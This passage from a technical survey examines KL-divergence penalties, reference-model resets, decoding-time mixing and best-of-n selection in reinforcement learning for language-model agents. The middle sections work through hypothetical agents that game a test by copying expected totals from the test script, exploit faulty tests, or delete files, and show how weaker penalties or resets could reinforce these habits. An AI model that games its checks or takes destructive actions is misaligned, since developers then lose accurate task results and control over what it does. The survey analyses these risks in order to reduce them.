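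With this rule the model reached 66.1% on MathVista, two points more than without a penalty. The score depended a good deal on the shape of the curve. A straight line, 1 − d, peaked at 63.5%, below the run with no penalty, and a cubic curve reached 64.6%. Hong and colleagues chose the best curve using the same benchmark they report, so its lead may be partly luck. The full method, which also discourages long wrong answers, raised the score on MMMU, a general benchmark, from 47.6% to 48.9%, whereas several other models trained for visual reasoning had lost general ability.

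### Correct answers only

Forgetting is a loss of things that the reference model did well, so there is little reason to preserve its mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this point. If the reference model is correct with probability q, its forward KL to the policy splits exactly into three parts:

KL(reference‖policy) = KL(right or wrong) + q · KL(among correct answers) + (1 − q) · KL(among wrong answers)

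The term for whether an answer is correct penalises the policy for becoming correct more often, and the term for wrong answers penalises it for changing the kinds of mistakes it makes. The paper's method, CoKL, keeps only the divergence among correct answers.

Suppose the reference model completes the invoice task with a script 20% of the time, completes it by reading each image separately 5% of the time, and fails the other 75%. The table compares two policies that both succeed 90% of the time.

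| | Script | Separate reading | Failure | Full forward KL (nats) | CoKL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.41 |

Policy A uses the two methods in the same proportion as the reference model, while policy B has almost stopped using one of them. The full KL is nearly the same for both policies, because most of it comes from the improvement in success. CoKL penalizes only the shift away from that method.

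The paper proves that, with CoKL, the best possible policy always succeeds at any β above zero and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers. It also proves that with a full KL penalty, in either direction, the best policy sometimes fails unless the reference model is already perfect, and that its failure rate approaches zero only as β does. Both proofs assume that the policy can represent any distribution, which a neural network cannot.

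Before training, the program samples answers from the reference model and stores those that pass a check. During training, it raises the probability of the stored answers and lowers the probability of the policy's own correct answers to the same questions. The two effects cancel when the policy produces the various correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

In the experiments, three Qwen3 models trained on mathematics and then on general chat. The scores below are rescaled. For mathematics, 100 means the second stage caused no loss and 0 means it caused as much loss as it did with no penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before the second stage and 100 is the score after it with no penalty.

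| Penalty | 0.6B: maths / chat | 1.7B: maths / chat | 4B: maths / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

CoKL had the best overall average at every size, but its lead over forward KL in mathematics was only one or two points. The larger difference was between forward and reverse KL. The −340 partly reflects the scaling, which magnifies differences if the run without a penalty forgot little, but this reverse KL run still forgot more than the run without a penalty.

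Much of CoKL's benefit seems to come from rehearsal. Without the term that trains on stored answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score dropped from 75 to 4. Removing the other term lowered the mathematics score only to 73 and the chat score by three points. CoKL therefore needs examples of the abilities worth keeping and a way to check them, whereas an ordinary KL penalty needs neither.

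### Limits for each turn

A turn is a more natural unit than a token for an agent, because it usually contains one decision and its result. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) varies the clipping range from turn to turn while training agents that answer questions with a search tool, but its objective contains no KL penalty.

After each search, the training program measures how much more probable the policy now finds the known correct answer. It compares this gain with the gains at the same turn in other attempts at the question, which gives a standardised score g. The clipping range for the turn is then

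range = base range · [1 + b · (2σ(g) − 1)]

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b sets the largest possible adjustment. With a base range of ±0.20 and b = 0.5, a turn one standard deviation above average gets about ±0.25 and a turn one below gets about ±0.15. Useful searches can thus change the policy more in a single update.

Across seven question-answering datasets and three base models, the method beat earlier reinforcement learning methods by an average of 1.75 points on questions that need several searches and 1.69 on simpler ones. The method also changes how credit is assigned to each turn, so these results do not isolate the effect of the clipping.

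Clipping limits each update separately, so the policy at a given turn can still drift far over many updates. A KL term with a separate β for each turn would penalize that accumulated drift.

The averaging in *A²TGPO* also hides changes in single decisions, because it uses the geometric mean of the probability ratios of all tokens in a turn. If one token out of 200 becomes five times as likely and the others stay the same, the turn's ratio is only 1.008, so a range of ±0.20 would not restrict the change. A turn-level KL penalty that added up the log-ratios would still count the whole change.

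### Decisions that escape the penalty

The tokens on which these methods relax the penalty are often important for safety, because an agent is likely to be uncertain when choosing between reporting a failure and hiding it, or between asking permission and going ahead. The formulas imply a risk at these tokens, but its size is unknown because the experiments measured accuracy, chat quality and forgetting, not harmful actions.

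Suppose the invoice agent cannot read one image. The reference model would try again with probability 0.39 and copy the expected total from the test script with probability 0.01; otherwise it would report the problem. Trying again earns an average reward of 0.2 and copying earns 1. At β = 1, the best policy is still about 17 times as likely to try again as to copy. At β = 0.2, it is more likely to copy than to try again, and with no penalty it always copies.

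The exemption matters only if the ordinary penalty would have been strong enough to help, and Archer's coefficient of 0.001 is too small for that. Copying adds at most ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, at that token, so the penalty would subtract less than 0.005 from the reward, while copying would add 0.8. A coefficient that small can steady training across thousands of routine tokens, but it cannot offset a large reward for one bad decision.

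The choice of signal also affects which decisions stay penalised. If the reference model almost always refuses to delete files, its confidence is high, so the rule of Vassoyan and colleagues keeps nearly the full penalty on that decision. Archer's rule could remove the penalty, because it depends on entropy. As training lowers the probability of refusal from 99.9% to 90%, the entropy of the decision rises from 0.008 to 0.33 nats, which may put it in the exempt 20% just as the behaviour starts to change.

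Loosening the penalty on rare successes can also reinforce exploits, which make up a larger share of successes when honest solutions are rare. Suppose an agent exploits a faulty test in 2% of its attempts. If it solves the task honestly 60% of the time, about 3% of its successes are exploits. If it solves the task honestly only 2% of the time, half of them are. The rule in *APO* would relax the penalty more in the second case. This is a practical concern for terminal agents, since Ivison and colleagues found weak tests in most of their generated tasks before repairing them.

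CoKL does not constrain how the agent fails. A failed attempt that deletes the invoices counts the same as one that leaves them intact, unless their rewards differ.

Developers could reduce these risks by setting a minimum β, regardless of entropy or difficulty, for certain actions, such as commands that delete files, change tests or send data. The training program can recognise many of these commands from their text. The minimum would have to be large compared with the reward at stake, and it would help only if the reference model already avoids those actions.

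## Changing the reference model during training

The methods described so far change the strength of the penalty, and most leave the reference model fixed. Developers can also change the reference model itself, again only during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that training on verifiable rewards with a fixed reference tends to stall after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated divergence from the reference comes to dominate the objective. If the reference model follows the policy, the penalty stays small and the policy can keep improving. But the policy can then end up far from the original model while staying close to its current reference.

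### How small steps add up

Suppose the invoice agent trains with β = 1 until it reaches the best possible policy. The training program then makes that policy the new reference model and starts another round with the same rewards. Every round multiplies the odds between two outputs by the same factor, so after n rounds

policy(x) ∝ original(x) · exp( n · r(x) / β )

This is the optimum for a fixed reference model and a coefficient of β/n, so five rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.2.

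| Round | Probability of checking every total | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 1.59 |

The five steps add up to 0.31 nats, but the policy finishes 1.59 nats from the original. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so five equal steps in one direction produce about 25 times the divergence of one. With enough rounds, the agent would always check every total, just as it would with no penalty. The coefficient then controls how fast the policy moves but doesn't limit how far it goes. Real runs usually reset the reference before the policy reaches the optimum, which makes each step smaller without removing the effect.

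### Periodic resets

ProRL, a method for long training runs, replaces the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy at intervals. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it also resets the optimiser's state, which typically includes running averages of past gradients. Between resets it keeps GRPO's ordinary penalty, whose pull on a token is proportional to

β · ( reference(token) / policy(token) − 1 )

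Immediately after a reset the two probabilities are equal and the pull is zero. It returns as the policy moves away from the snapshot.

The measured KL falls to zero at every reset, so a chart of it doesn't show the total drift. The drop could also make an adaptive controller change β when it shouldn't. The rule of Ziegler and colleagues, for example, would lower β after every reset, as it does at the start of training.

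### Anchoring to the best checkpoint

How well a reset works depends on the policy it copies. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the training reward kept rising while accuracy on new mathematics problems fell. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition peaked. They then made this best checkpoint the reference model and continued training from it with different values of β.

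Without a KL penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately. Coefficients of 0.001 (the value used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1), 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the collapse. A coefficient of 1.0 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. When Huang and colleagues measured divergence from the base model instead of the best checkpoint, performance fell rapidly.

They conclude that reverse KL is not enough to keep training both stable and improving. They argue that it penalises new behaviour but lets the policy lose good solutions that the reference model could produce. Measurements after 100 steps fit this account, since raising β cut reverse KL sharply but reduced forward KL much less. This is probably not the whole explanation, because their main runs used k3 in the loss, whose gradient follows forward KL at each token, and runs with k2, whose gradient follows reverse KL, failed in the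 same way. Both penalties act only on text that the policy still generates, so neither can directly restore a line of reasoning that it no longer produces.

Their alternative, ARMOR, puts such reasoning back into the training data. The program samples up to four answers per question from the reference model and adds a correct one to each group of 15 answers from the policy. It also replaces the probabilities in the clipped ratio with mixtures:

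ratio = [ α · policy + (1 − α) · reference ] / [ α · sampling policy + (1 − α) · reference ]

This gives the policy more room to relearn what the reference model does often. Suppose the sampling policy gives a token a probability of 0.01, the reference model gives it 0.5, and α is 15/16. With an upper clipping limit of 28%, clipping removes the incentive to raise the token's probability above 0.0128 under the ordinary ratio and above 0.022 under the mixed ratio.

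Continuing from the best checkpoint with ARMOR raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 45.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 accuracy, which is part of this average, but both models also improved on the other two benchmarks. The added answers prevented the collapse, and the mixed ratio accounted for much of the further improvement. Without the added answers, accuracy with the mixed ratio peaked higher than with DAPO but eventually collapsed.

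Resetting ARMOR's reference model every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher accuracy than never resetting it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, resetting at every step gave fast early gains but made later training unstable, and freezing the reference after step 110 or 180 fixed the instability. The best interval may therefore change during a run. ARMOR's reference model supplies training examples, so these results may not hold for one used only in a KL penalty.

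### A moving average of the weights

Resets change the reference model abruptly. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, change it gradually, with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

new reference weights = η · old reference weights + (1 − η) · policy weights

They set η to 0.99 and apply the rule every 10 training steps, so the original weights still make up 82% of the reference after 200 steps and half after about 690. Zhou's image agent used a similar moving average in its self-training phase.

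Zhang and Ba analyse a simplified case in which the reward keeps pushing the weights in the same direction and the reference moves after every update. The gap between the policy and the reference then settles at

gap = a · g / ( 1 − η + a · β · λ )

where a is the learning rate and g is the reward gradient. λ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to a change of weights in that direction.

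Suppose a · β · λ is 0.01. With a frozen reference (η = 1), the policy stops once it has moved as far as 100 unpenalised updates would take it. With η = 0.99, the gap between the policy and the reference settles at the distance of only 50 such updates. But both keep moving at half the policy's unpenalised speed, so the policy's distance from the original reference grows without limit.

*EMA Policy Gradient* also introduces the top-k estimator of KL divergence. At each position, the program calculates the exact contributions of the k most likely tokens and samples one token, z, to stand for all the others:

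KL ≈ Σ policy(j) · ln [ policy(j) / reference(j) ] + s · ln [ policy(z) / reference(z) ]

The sum runs over the top k tokens, and s is the total probability of the rest. If the 32 most likely tokens cover 99% of the probability, the random part has a weight of only 0.01, so the estimate varies much less than one based on a single sampled token. Another term always equals zero but corrects the gradient. Without it, training also shifts probability from the top tokens to the rest, which keeps the outputs more random.

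Zhang and Ba tested both ideas on a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. They set β to 0.001. The table gives the average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.9 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2 |
| Moving-average reference, k3 | 34.8 |
| Moving-average reference, top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
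| The same, with an extra push towards unlikely tokens | 42.5 |
| Moving-average reference, top-k forward KL | 42.3 |

The moving average alone added 3.6 points. Most of the remaining gain came from the top-k estimator, but only when combined with forward KL or the extra push towards unlikely tokens. This suggests that keeping the outputs varied mattered at least as much as measuring reverse KL accurately. But the forward KL run used half the learning rate of the others, so the comparison is not exact. In separate runs with the top-k estimator, a moving average with η = 0.99 also did better than a fixed reference.

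The gains were largest on questions that need several searches. On Bamboogle, a set of such questions, accuracy rose from 12.8% with GRPO to 34.7% with top-k forward KL. The full method also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%.

WARP, an earlier method, also uses a moving-average reference but applies the KL penalty to the whole sequence, so each token is also penalized for later divergence. It scored only 10.6% on the search tasks. Zhang and Ba argue that penalizing each token separately is better suited to long outputs with reliable rewards. But Shah and colleagues got their best results on short replies with k1 in the reward, which also penalizes earlier tokens for later divergence. The difference in output length may explain why these findings disagree. However, WARP is a complete method of its own, so its low score doesn't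 establish that penalizing the whole sequence is worse.

### The sampling policy as the reference

The reference model can also be the sampling policy, which changes with every batch. The penalty then limits the size of each update, like a trust region, but does not penalize distance from the original model.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this reference for an 8-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer. The agent can click and type on the screen or call text tools, for example to set a spreadsheet cell directly. Before training, it used a tool on only 17.8% of tasks. The researchers added 0.1 to the advantage of each step in which the agent made a new, successful tool call, which was more than the roughly 0.07 that the task's outcome typically contributed.

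With a penalty on divergence from the sampling policy (β = 0.02), the agent's tool use rose from 3% to 33% of spreadsheet tasks within 23 training steps. A penalty on divergence from the base model cancelled the bonus because, Fan and colleagues explain, it pulled the policy back more at each step than the bonus moved it.

The sampling-policy penalty was probably very weak in these runs. The researchers report that the ratio between the policy's and the sampling policy's probabilities stayed at 1.0, where k3 and its gradient are zero. If so, they were close to comparing a base-model penalty with no penalty. They also trained each configuration only once.

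Accuracy on held-out tasks stayed the same despite the change in behaviour, because many tool calls ran without errors but did nothing useful. For example, none of 23 find-and-replace calls with search patterns achieved its purpose, although the software reported success. The base-model penalty had therefore blocked a habit that brought no benefit here. It might equally have blocked a useful one, because a KL penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not on whether it helps.

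*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) gives clearer evidence that penalising divergence from the sampling policy can steady training. Kaddour trained small transformers from scratch to produce short sequences of symbols, and rewarded them only when the entire sequence was correct. There was no earlier model worth preserving, so the GRPO baseline penalised reverse KL from the sampling policy, with β = 0.04. The table gives the percentage of sequences that contained a mistake after training.

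| Sequence length | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | Over 95 |

The program updated the policy several times on each batch, so the policy could move away from the one that had sampled the data, and the penalty limited this movement. If every attempt in a group earned the same reward, for example because all of them failed, the group contributed nothing to the reward part of the update, but after the first update on a batch its penalty still pulled the policy back towards the sampling policy. In another experiment, Kaddour left out all such groups, and the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

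Kaddour's own method applies the formula for the optimal policy to each group of sampled answers, with the sampling policy as the reference, and uses the result as the training target. The error at length 7 was 6.9%. The models were tiny and the tasks artificial. An agent that starts from a capable language model can also lose existing abilities during training, and a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy does little to prevent this.

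### A reference model that rewrites answers

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, keep the reference model frozen but use it to edit the policy's answers. Given the question and the policy's answer, the reference model rewrites the answer with as few changes as possible. They train the policy to produce the rewrite only if it earns a higher reward than the original answer.

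If the invoice agent wrote a script that misplaced a decimal point, the reference model would copy the script and correct that line. The lines before the correction would add almost nothing to the loss, because the policy already assigns them high probability. A KL penalty would instead apply wherever the script differed from what the reference model tends to write, including the parts that work.

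Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on programming problems. With a fixed KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence from the starting model levelled off. With no constraint, the reward eventually collapsed. With the rewrites, both the reward and the divergence kept rising and training remained stable. In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model, the average score on four benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% after DAPO and 33.0% after DAPO with rewrites.

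The rewrites increased training time by 48%. They also gave the policy corrected answers to learn from, and in the programming tasks the editor could see each answer's reward, so the gain does not come only from a better constraint. The method would be harder to apply to a multi-step agent. If the editor changes the third command of thirty, the environment's later replies no longer match it, and the program would have to rerun the task from that point.

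The constraint also depends entirely on the reward. For programming problems, the editor is instructed to copy unchanged any answer with a full score. If the policy gets that score by exploiting a faulty test, the editor should still copy the answer, and a legitimate solution could not score higher.

### Distance from the original model

Developers may have tested the original model for refusals, honesty and safe use of tools. Penalizing divergence from that model gives some reason to expect similar behaviour after training. Once the reference changes, a low KL divergence means only that the policy resembles a recent version of itself or a checkpoint chosen for its accuracy.

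In the earlier example of the unreadable invoice image, the best policy with a fixed reference and β = 1 is about 17 times as likely to try again as to copy the expected total from the test script. If the program resets the reference after each round, the odds shift towards copying by a factor of 2.2 each time, and after five rounds copying is more likely than trying again.

A reset can also make a fault that training has already introduced harder to remove. If the agent copies half the time when the program takes the snapshot, the new reference model will too. If the developers then fix the test, the penalty will slow the agent's move away from copying. A moving average carries the same risk, and at the settings Zhang and Ba used, the fault would take hundreds of steps to fade from the average.

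The experiments with moving references give little evidence of how serious this is, because they mostly measured accuracy, reward and tool use. *ARMOR* reports scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which give some evidence about wider abilities but not about harmful actions. After the extra training on mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter DAPO model's score rose from 38.3% to 42.5%. In a run based on a different algorithm, the score fell from 40.8% to 39.0%.

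Developers could keep a second, weaker penalty on divergence from the original:

J(policy) = average reward − β₁ · KL(policy‖latest reference) − β₂ · KL(policy‖original)

If every round reaches its optimum, repeated resets now converge to original(x) · exp(r(x)/β₂) / Z, so β₂ determines how far the agent ends up from the original model, and β₁ affects only how quickly it gets there. With β₂ = 1, the agent in the example would remain about 17 times as likely to try again as to copy, however many resets took place. The second penalty also restores the limit on improvement that resets are meant to remove, and it requires running one more model on every sample. A precaution that takes less compute is to measure divergence from the original at intervals, without penalising it, and to repeat the safety tests on each snapshot before it becomes the new reference.

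## Limiting divergence while a trained agent is running

After training, the weights are fixed and the KL coefficient has no further effect. Developers who keep the reference model can still run it beside the trained policy and combine the two models' probabilities at every token. Developers can also let the agent propose several actions and execute only the best one.

### Mixing the two models

The usual mixture is geometric:

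mixture(x) ∝ reference(x)^(1−λ) · policy(x)^λ

At λ = 0 this is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the trained policy. Values above 1 move it further from the reference than training did.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that changing λ has the same effect as changing β. If the policy is the optimum for β, then policy(x)/reference(x) equals exp(r(x)/β)/Z. The mixture is the reference multiplied by this ratio to the power λ, so

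mixture(x) ∝ reference(x) · exp( r(x) / (β/λ) )

This is the optimum for a coefficient of β/λ. In the invoice example, the best policy at β = 0.2 checks every total with probability 0.66. Mixing it with the reference model at λ = 0.5 lowers that probability to 0.28, the same as retraining to the optimum at β = 0.4 would give.

The proof applies to whole outputs, but normalising over every possible output is impractical, so their method, DeRa, mixes the two models one token at a time. It multiplies the policy's logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) by λ and the reference model's by 1 − λ, adds them, and samples the next token from the resulting distribution.

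This is only an approximation, because the value of an early choice depends on what the agent will do later. Suppose both models install a text-extraction tool half the time. If the agent doesn't install it, the models behave identically from then on. If it does, ten more choices follow, and at each one the policy picks the useful option with probability 0.9 and the reference model with probability 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the token-by-token mixture still installs the tool half the time. The exact mixture installs it in only 0.6% of attempts, because under the stronger penalty the later choices would go wrong too often, or diverge too much from the reference model, for the installation to be worthwhile.

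The approximation worked well on short outputs. Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then compared mixtures at λ from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the matching coefficients. A stronger language model rated the mixtures' and retrained models' summaries of 1,000 posts about equally. Results from both methods also showed that β = 0.1 had been too strong. Errors like the one in the installation example have little room to build up in a short summary, so these results are weak evidence of how well the approximation would work on a 30-turn task.

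A mixture closer to the reference model can be less safe. When Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, it refused at λ = 1 but gave instructions at λ = 0, because their reference was the model before preference training. At λ = 10 it still warned against the idea, but the text began to lose coherence.

### A divergence budget for each token

A constant λ does not keep the divergence constant, because the divergence also depends on how much the two models disagree at each token. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) instead sets a divergence budget and calculates the mixing weight from it. The method is meant to stop a large model from reciting copyrighted books, so its reference is a small model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, it finds the distribution closest to the large model's among those whose reverse KL from the small model's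 is within the limit. This distribution is always a geometric mixture of the two models' distributions.

The limit for each token depends on what the program has spent so far:

limit = (tokens so far, including this one) · k − divergence already spent − debt

If the result is negative, the limit is zero and the program samples only from the reference model. The debt is a deduction for prompts that the large model seems to have memorised. By the chain rule, the divergence of the whole output is at most k times the maximum length.

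Carrying unspent budget forward suits agents because their divergence tends to be concentrated in a few decisions. In the turn described earlier, 199 routine tokens diverge by 0.0005 nats each, and training has raised the probability of checking at the final token from 0.1 to 0.9. A fixed limit of 0.01 nats per token would hold that probability to about 0.145. If the agent could carry unspent budget forward, it would have 1.90 nats available at the final token, enough for the full change, which needs 1.76.

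The same feature is a risk in a long task, because after 6,000 routine tokens the agent would have saved about 57 nats, enough to permit almost any single command. A simple remedy would be to cap the amount it can save.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the large model and a 1.8-billion-parameter reference, the method removed at least 75% of the excess copying while keeping a factual accuracy of 0.53. The best competing method reached 0.44 at that level of protection, and the small model alone reached 0.09. Carrying unused budget forward also worked better than a fixed limit per token or a single total that could be used at any time. The formal guarantee is looser than these results suggest. The smallest budget He and colleagues tried was 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats over 200 tokens. A budget of that size could make an output certain even if the reference model would produce it only once in 485 million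 attempts.

Other methods intervene only when the model's confidence is low. In *To Intervene or Not* (2026), an unaligned model generates text on its own until the probability of its top choice falls below a threshold, and an aligned model then supplies the token. The paper reports mixed results across pairs of models and tasks, with the score rising by 0.19 in one case and falling by 0.33 in another. The method also does not intervene when the unaligned model is confident about a harmful action.

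### Choosing among candidates

Best-of-n sampling keeps whichever of n candidates a scorer ranks highest. It limits divergence automatically, without an explicit KL constraint or a second set of token probabilities.

To see why, place all possible outputs on a scale from 0 to 1 by their rank. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n samples lands at position u with density n · u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

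∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln( n·u^(n−1) ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers often used this formula as the exact divergence of best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much lower when there are few distinct outputs. Suppose a policy finishes at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs a check, and the scorer prefers finishing. With 16 candidates, the probability of finishing at once rises to 0.81 and the divergence is 1.42 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

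The bound on an agent's divergence depends heavily on whether the program selects among whole attempts or among actions at every turn. Beirami and colleagues show that repeated selection multiplies the single-choice bound by the expected number of choices.

| Candidates | Bound for one choice (nats) | Bound over 30 turns (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 19 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 55 |
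| 64 | 3.17 | 95 |

Choosing the best of 16 complete attempts produces at most 1.84 nats of divergence, while choosing the best of 16 actions at each of 30 turns can produce up to 55. The program would have to choose among about 2 × 10²⁴ complete attempts to reach the same bound. To be sure of staying within 12 nats, the trajectory's divergence in the earlier 30-turn example, it could sample only two candidates per turn. The actual divergence is probably well below the bound, because many turns offer little choice. The bound also limits only divergence from the policy that generates the candidates, and that policy may already be far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

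Best-of-n also cannot make any output more than n times as likely, a limit that a KL budget lacks. If the policy would take an action once in a million turns, choosing among 16 candidates raises that probability to at most 16 in a million. A KL budget of 1.84 nats alone would let it rise to about 17%. The protection is weaker over several turns, since earlier selections can steer the agent into situations where the action is more common.

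Choosing an action at every turn also requires a scorer that can judge actions before their results are known. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf language model as the scorer, without having it simulate consequences or learn to predict the final reward. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) trains a verifier for agents in physical environments. The verifier reasons about each candidate action several times, giving a yes-or-no verdict each time, and the agent executes the action with the highest average verdict.

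### When the scorer is wrong

The KL bound holds regardless of how good the scorer is. Gao and colleagues had already found that best-of-n can over-optimise a learned reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this is inevitable and offers a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the best value of a setting such as the number of candidates.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rises and then falls with more candidates. To counter this, the method lowers the scores of unusual answers. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and a large prediction error signals that the reward model may be unreliable. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

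Another option, *soft* best-of-n, picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(reward/β) instead of always taking the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the result approaches the KL-penalised optimum as n grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, its bound on the remaining divergence with 16 candidates is 0.017 nats at β = 1 but 1.19 nats at β = 0.2, so a weak penalty needs many more candidates for the same bound.

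The most relevant experiment for agents comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements on 60 simulated tasks with safety rules. The robot chose up to 40 times per task, each time from as many as 75 short movements. At these maximums, the KL bound is 133 nats per task. A physics simulator predicted the outcome of each movement and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers then added errors to the simulator, such as noise in the positions of objects.

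| | 1 candidate | 75 candidates, faulty scorer | 75 candidates, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed safely (%) | 43.8 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Attempts that broke a safety rule (%) | 10.3 | 9.1 | 4.5 |

Even a faulty scorer helped a little on average, but it lost most of the safety benefit, and on some tasks more candidates made results worse. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with a simulator that exaggerated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the effect clearly, and each percentage comes from only 50 attempts.

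They also tried discarding every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. When object positions were noisy, the number of unsafe decisions that remained despite this filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger search finds more movements that look safe only because the simulator is wrong, and no filter based on the same predictions can remove those.

Soft selection recovered part of the loss. With 75 candidates and a simulator that underestimated the arm's response, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. It helped less with noisy positions, and the best degree of softness depended on the error. Developers would need to tune both the softness and the number of candidates against real outcomes, because the scorer's ratings can keep rising while results get worse.

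### Training on the job

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on a task. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used it to look for record solutions to individual problems. An open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters made 512 attempts at each problem in each of 50 steps, learning from them after every step. One run cost about $500. In a task to write faster code for a graphics processor, the model's code ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

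One of the method's two uses of KL divergence is a familiar penalty on divergence from the starting model. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, treats this penalty as optional and applies it to each token based only on the divergence at that token's position.

The other limits how strongly an update favours the best attempts. The program gives each attempt in a group of 64 a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and adjusts the steepness until the weights diverge from equal weights by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Sharing all the weight equally among half the group would produce the same divergence. A single outstanding attempt can receive at most about 31% of the weight, however large its lead. Small improvements late in the run still affect the update.

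Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the method with taking the best of 25,600 attempts by the unchanged model. The distribution of attempts selected this way can diverge from the unchanged model's by at most 9.2 nats, and selection cannot make any solution more than 25,600 times as likely. Training has no such limit, because each step starts from a policy that earlier successes have already changed.

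These runs needed one good solution, so it hardly mattered if the model forgot everything else. An agent that keeps serving users needs to keep its other abilities. In Zhou's image agent, accuracy collapsed during test-time training without a KL limit. Safety tests from before deployment also become less informative, since they were run on weights the agent no longer uses.

### The cost over a long task

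Running two models of the same size roughly doubles the time and memory that each token needs. In an agent, the second model must also process every tool output and store its own copy of the history. A smaller reference model adds much less overhead. With one, He and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1.1 times. Both models must normally share a vocabulary, although a slower version of *Anchored Decoding* avoids this by mixing the models' predictions over bytes instead of tokens. Developers also need access to both models' token probabilities, which rules out services that return only text.

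Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, put both sets of probabilities into one model by adding a trainable copy of its bottom layer. The program still carries two streams through the remaining layers, so it needs extra memory and produces text more slowly. In one of four models, which had 7 billion parameters, increasing λ from 0.5 to 2 raised the score for the first reply in a two-turn chat test from 8.17 to 8.51 out of 10, but lowered the score for the second from 7.53 to 5.58. A single-turn test would not have shown this drop. An ordinary mixture of two complete models scored 8.28 on the second reply, so the added layer probably caused the drop.

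Of these mixture experiments, that two-turn chat test came closest to an agent's task. The others used summaries, mathematics problems and short passages of text, and none had a model act on a tool's output. The experiments don't show that a mixture of two competent agents is itself competent. The mixture could begin one model's plan and continue with the other's, leaving a half-finished sequence of commands that neither model would have written alone.

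Selecting actions avoids this within a turn because each candidate comes from a single model, but it uses far more computation. With 16 candidates per turn, the invoice agent would write 96,000 tokens instead of 6,000, and the scorer would judge 480 candidates. The agent can write the candidates in parallel, but it must wait for the scorer before each of its 30 actions.

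## Effects on agents' task success and training stability

Few studies change only the penalty coefficient β while training an agent, and most of those compare a small penalty with none. In these comparisons, the penalty usually lowers task success or makes no clear difference. It can make a training collapse less severe, but collapses in long tasks often have causes that a penalty on divergence from the reference model does not address.

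### The Echo Trap

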